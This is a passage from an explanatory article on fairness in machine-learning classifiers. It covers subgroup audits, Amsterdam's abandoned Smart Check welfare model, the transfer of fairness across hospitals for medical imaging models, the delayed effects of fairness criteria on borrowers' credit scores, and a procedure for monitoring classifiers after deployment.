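Preethi Lahoti and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2020 with adversarially reweighted learning. A second, simpler model uses people's features and recorded outcomes to learn for whom the main model makes large errors, and gives those people more weight in training. The second model cannot easily pick out labels that are wrong at random, because the affected people have nothing in common besides the errors. But if one hospital's records are unreliable, and other features reveal which patients went there, it may give those patients more weight.

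Other methods need some group labels, but fewer than usual. *Beyond Metadata* mentions three: giving extra weight to cases that an earlier model found difficult, retraining only a network's last layer, and adjusting the weights of the training examples in a second, outer stage of training. None of these replaces an audit, because an organisation without any group labels can train a model this way but cannot check whether a particular group's error rate has fallen.

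### Why no search can protect every subgroup

An imperfect classifier is wrong about everyone in the subgroup of people it misclassified, so it cannot meet a standard that covers every possible subgroup. Kearns and colleagues compare such a standard to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. The auditor therefore has to limit the audit to subgroups with fairly simple descriptions, and should set that limit before looking at the errors.

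How far to restrict the family of subgroups is a matter of judgement. A larger family can reveal more failures, but it takes more data and computing time to search and makes it easier to mistake noise for a pattern. The worst of thousands of subgroups will usually look worse in the data used for the search than it really is. An auditor can deal with this by searching half the data and measuring the gap again in the other half.

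Even a well-chosen family gives small subgroups little protection, because the audit multiplies each gap by the subgroup's size. With γ = 0.005, roughly the level reached on Communities and Crime, the largest gaps that would pass are:

| Subgroup's size | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 5 percentage points |
| 1% | 50 percentage points |
| 0.5% | 100 percentage points |

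The classifier could wrongly flag everyone in the smallest subgroup and nobody else, and still pass the subgroup audit. Foulds (2019) criticises the audit for this reason, and notes that his own measure, differential fairness, does not give small intersections less weight. But differential fairness becomes unreliable when an intersection contains few people, and weighting by size was meant to solve that problem. Multicalibration also protects only subgroups above a minimum size.

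An automatic search is best at finding large or medium-sized subgroups that nobody thought to check. An organisation worried about a small subgroup, such as deaf applicants or patients with a rare condition, has to name it in advance and recruit enough people from it to measure their error rate directly.

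## Whether equality survives in use

A classifier with equal error rates in testing may not keep them once an organisation starts using it. The people it classifies may differ from those in the test data, and its decisions may change their circumstances. The city of Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs an investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over this decision. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias. The most detailed account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent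 years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which draws on the model's code and on group totals that the city calculated for the journalists.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Each case was labelled according to whether it had been worth investigating, a judgement the city admitted was subjective. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, although caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients.

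The city decided to spread wrongful flags evenly across groups. It measured them as a share of everyone in the group, whereas the false positive rate counts only people whose applications did not need investigating:

false positive share = false positives / everyone = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The results by nationality were:

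| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants fared 29% worse, but their false positive rate was 70% higher. The gap between the two measures comes from different base rates, which the figures imply were 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The model could therefore wrongly flag a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants. By the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants, which shows how the criteria conflict when base rates differ.

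The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

### Closing one gap and widening others

The city reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In *Researchworthiness*, a public entry about the model in the Algorithm Register, the city said Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

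Two groups can have equal false positive shares but different false positive rates. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, the base rates above would give false positive rates of 28% for Dutch people and 37% for non-Dutch people. The gap in precision between the groups also grew substantially after reweighting.

The reweighting affected groups that the city had not considered. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap widened. The city had not checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, women with a migration background.

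### The 2023 pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The nationality gap reversed, and Dutch applicants now had the higher share of wrongful flags. The model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

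The published data explain the extra investigations fairly well. A model trained on cases with a base rate above 50% will tend to give scores that are too high when it is used on a population where far fewer people need investigating. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold.

The reversal is harder to explain, because lower base rates alone would have pushed the gap the other way. If reweighting had produced the false positive rates of 28% and 37% calculated above, and 90% of the pilot's applicants in both groups did not need investigating, the model would have wrongly flagged about 25% of all Dutch applicants and 34% of all non-Dutch ones. The reweighting may have overcorrected for a population unlike the one in the test, or investigators may have judged the new cases differently.

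Chance could also have played a part. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean a gap of 3.3 ± 3.6 percentage points, which chance could explain. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the gap would be 6.6 ± 4.6 points, too large to put down to chance.

Data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the city gave the journalists confusion matrices for one attribute at a time. These cannot show how Dutch women fared or whether the mix of applicants had changed. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model did not quite match its bias report.

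Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been hard for him to justify continuing with such a biased model. The team had wanted about another year to test and improve it, but could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed the screening. According to the city's analysis, they were biased against women and Dutch people.

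### Why a fixed model's error rates change

A group's error rate is an average over easy and hard cases, so it can change even if the model treats every kind of case exactly as before. Suppose a fraud check wrongly flags 5% of honest claims with simple paperwork and 40% of those with complicated paperwork, whichever group the claimant belongs to. When the insurer tests it, a fifth of honest claims in each group are complicated. A year later, many people in group 2 have taken on second jobs, and half of their honest claims are complicated:

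| | Complicated claims | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, test | 20% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% |
| Group 2, test | 20% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% |
| Group 1, a year later | 20% | 12% |
| Group 2, a year later | 50% | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5% |

The insurer can test whether the mix of cases is responsible by applying the original mix to the new error rates. The check still wrongly flags 5% of simple claims and 40% of complicated ones, so the adjusted rate for group 2 is still 12%. A rise in the adjusted rate would have meant that the check was doing worse on the same kinds of case. Honest people in group 2 now face more investigations either way. If the mix has changed, the insurer needs to handle complicated claims better, but a higher error rate within one kind of case suggests that the model or the data it receives needs attention.

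The same averaging happens when a hospital adopts a model developed elsewhere. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divides patients at new hospitals into those who resemble the development data and those who do not. Performance was markedly worse for the second group in every case, but this was not visible in the usual overall figure.

### Moving a medical model to another hospital

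In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether error rates that are equal across groups at one hospital stay equal at others. They used six training methods to train 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, then tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured differences between demographic groups in the rate of missed diagnoses among ill patients. At the original hospital, several methods nearly eliminated these differences without making the models much worse at ranking patients by risk.

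Models that ranked patients well in Boston generally did so elsewhere, but equality between groups carried over much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute studied, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a weak positive correlation. In others the correlation was very strong, such as 0.98 for the gaps between age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs.

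In one example, a model trained at Stanford predicted whether an X-ray showed nothing wrong, so a false positive meant declaring an ill patient healthy. The false positive rates for women and men were almost identical at Stanford. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points. Yang and colleagues break down such changes with a simple identity:

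new gap = old gap + change for women − change for men

The identity shows which group the move affected most, but not why. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) proposes statistical tests to identify which relationships in the data have changed, because the right correction depends on the kind of change. The paper reports that the real changes in two medical applications were more complicated than researchers often assume.

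Yang and colleagues compared ways for a developer who cannot test at the new hospital to choose a model using only data from the original one. Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographic groups led to smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This does not guarantee a smaller gap at any particular hospital.

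A new hospital therefore needs its own test, which requires reliable diagnoses. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that experts' labels are expensive and that a hospital adopting a model usually won't have them.

Whether a model performs equally across groups also depends on the measure. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports that, within one hospital, chest X-ray models had different false positive rates for different racial groups at a shared threshold, but no significant difference in AUC. If one group's scores are all slightly higher, the model can rank patients equally well within each group and still flag a larger share of that group's healthy patients, which a hospital that monitored only AUC would miss.

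Retraining on more data can create new gaps. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive care, adding data from other hospitals improved the overall AUC at one test hospital in every case, but significantly lowered it for Black patients there. The number of patients added from a group was not significantly related to how much the results for that group changed.

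### What decisions do to the groups

A classifier can also change the people it classifies. For example, a borrower's credit score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how fairness criteria affect a group's average score after one round of lending.

In their simulations, repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. For someone with a probability *p* of repaying, the expected change is:

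75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

Borrowers gain on average from a loan if *p*, their probability of repaying, is above two-thirds, and lose on average if it is below. If a default costs the bank four times what a good loan earns, the bank makes money only when *p* is above 80%. A fairness criterion can therefore help borrowers between these two figures, who gain on average from loans that a profit-maximising bank would refuse.

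Suppose a disadvantaged group has 1,000 members, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have 75%, 200 have 60% and 400 have 40%. The bank lends to the safest people first:

| Who gets a loan | True positive rate | Change in group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% band only | 30% | +10.5 |
| 75% band too | 54% | +14.3 |
| 60% band too | 74% | +11.3 |
| 188 people from the 40% band too | 86% | 0 |
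| Everyone | 100% | −12.8 |

Without a fairness criterion, the bank lends only to the top band. Under equal opportunity, if the disadvantaged group is much smaller than the other group, the bank will keep the true positive rate for both groups close to the rate that is most profitable in the larger one. A rate of 54% would help the disadvantaged group, 86% would leave its average score unchanged, and any higher rate would lower that score.

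Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the group has a few very safe borrowers and many risky ones. The bank may then lend to a smaller share of this group than of the other group, but still reach a larger share of its reliable borrowers. Equalising true positive rates then means refusing some of those reliable borrowers.

Liu and colleagues applied their model to the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, but included only white and Black people. When a default cost four times what a good loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black people, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times as much, neither criterion lowered the average. The results also depend on how well the bank judges risk. If it underestimates a group's ability to repay, it lends too little, and a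 criterion that increases lending is more likely to help.

The model covers a single round and assumes that being refused a loan does not affect anyone's score. Later researchers studied longer periods. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, summarise the main finding that enforcing a criterion in every round may not produce fairness over the whole period and can harm the disadvantaged group.

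Their own results are more encouraging about some policies. A lender loses little by accepting someone just below its break-even point, and if that person repays, they are a safer customer next time. In one simulation on the same credit data, repayment and default changed scores by the same amounts as above, and refusal lowered them by 50. The most profitable threshold for Black applicants in the first round was about 655. By the next round, for any threshold between 655 and about 580, some lower threshold was better for the lender, the applicants or both, and worse for neither. This held under the worst-group criterion for rejection rates, which left the threshold for white applicants almost unchanged. Equalising rejection rates instead meant also refusing more white applicants, and the lender then did best by ignoring fairness.

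Valdrighi and colleagues also found that better accuracy can be a sign of harm. In an extreme version of the simulation, credit scores could never rise, and they fell by 150 points after a default. Lending to more Black applicants led to more defaults, which lowered their scores. The model's accuracy then improved because more of the people it rejected were unlikely to repay. A false negative rate can be misleading in the same way. If a refusal makes someone less creditworthy, that person no longer counts as wrongly refused.

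### A monitoring procedure

Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring a medical model's results for each group, along with what happens to the patients. The same applies to other classifiers, but an organisation has to work with outcomes that arrive late or not at all. It can start with what is available immediately and add the other checks as outcomes come in:

| What to recompute | What it requires | How often |
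|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, average scores and mix of cases | Decisions and group membership | Monthly |
| False positive share and precision | Outcomes for flagged people | Monthly, as cases close |
| True and false positive rates | Also outcomes for a random sample of unflagged people | Quarterly, if there are enough cases |
| Base rates and later effects, such as debt or illness | Follow-up records | Yearly |

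A city can calculate Amsterdam's measure, the false positive share, without investigating anyone who wasn't flagged. But the share changes whenever the base rate does, so the city would still need the random sample to interpret it.

The organisation should repeat every check before it retrains the model, changes the threshold or uses the model somewhere new. The checks should cover the groups whose error rates it equalised, other groups the adjustment might affect, such as parents in Amsterdam, and any combinations of groups with enough people. If possible, the organisation should leave a random share of cases to the old process, so it can tell whether a new gap comes from the model or from a change in the applicants.

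Results for small groups have to accumulate over several periods. The Amsterdam pilot handled about 1,600 applications in roughly three months. If 90% of applications needed no investigation, a group that made up a tenth of applicants would supply 144 such cases in that time. By the earlier calculation, distinguishing a false positive rate of 15% from one of 10% requires at least 400 or so such cases, or more than eight months of applications.

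Repeated checks for a gap need the same correction as tests of many gaps at once. Testing monthly at the 0.4% significance level keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%.

The organisation should decide before launch what would make it stop. This is rare in at least one field. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 11 compared results between groups of patients, and none had set a fairness threshold in advance. Reasonable grounds for taking a system out of use are:

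- The whole interval for a gap in the chosen error rate lies beyond the largest acceptable gap.
- One group's error rate exceeds a fixed maximum, even if every other group's does too.
- The system does no better than the process it replaced.
- People in one group are worse off after its decisions than similar people under the old process.
- The organisation can no longer obtain the outcomes or group data it needs to check.

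If a gap looks too large but its confidence interval includes acceptable values, the organisation can let the model keep scoring cases while staff make decisions without seeing the scores. The organisation can then collect more data without exposing anyone to the model's errors. The Amsterdam pilot did not improve on the caseworkers, which would have been enough reason to stop it, whatever had caused the gaps between groups.
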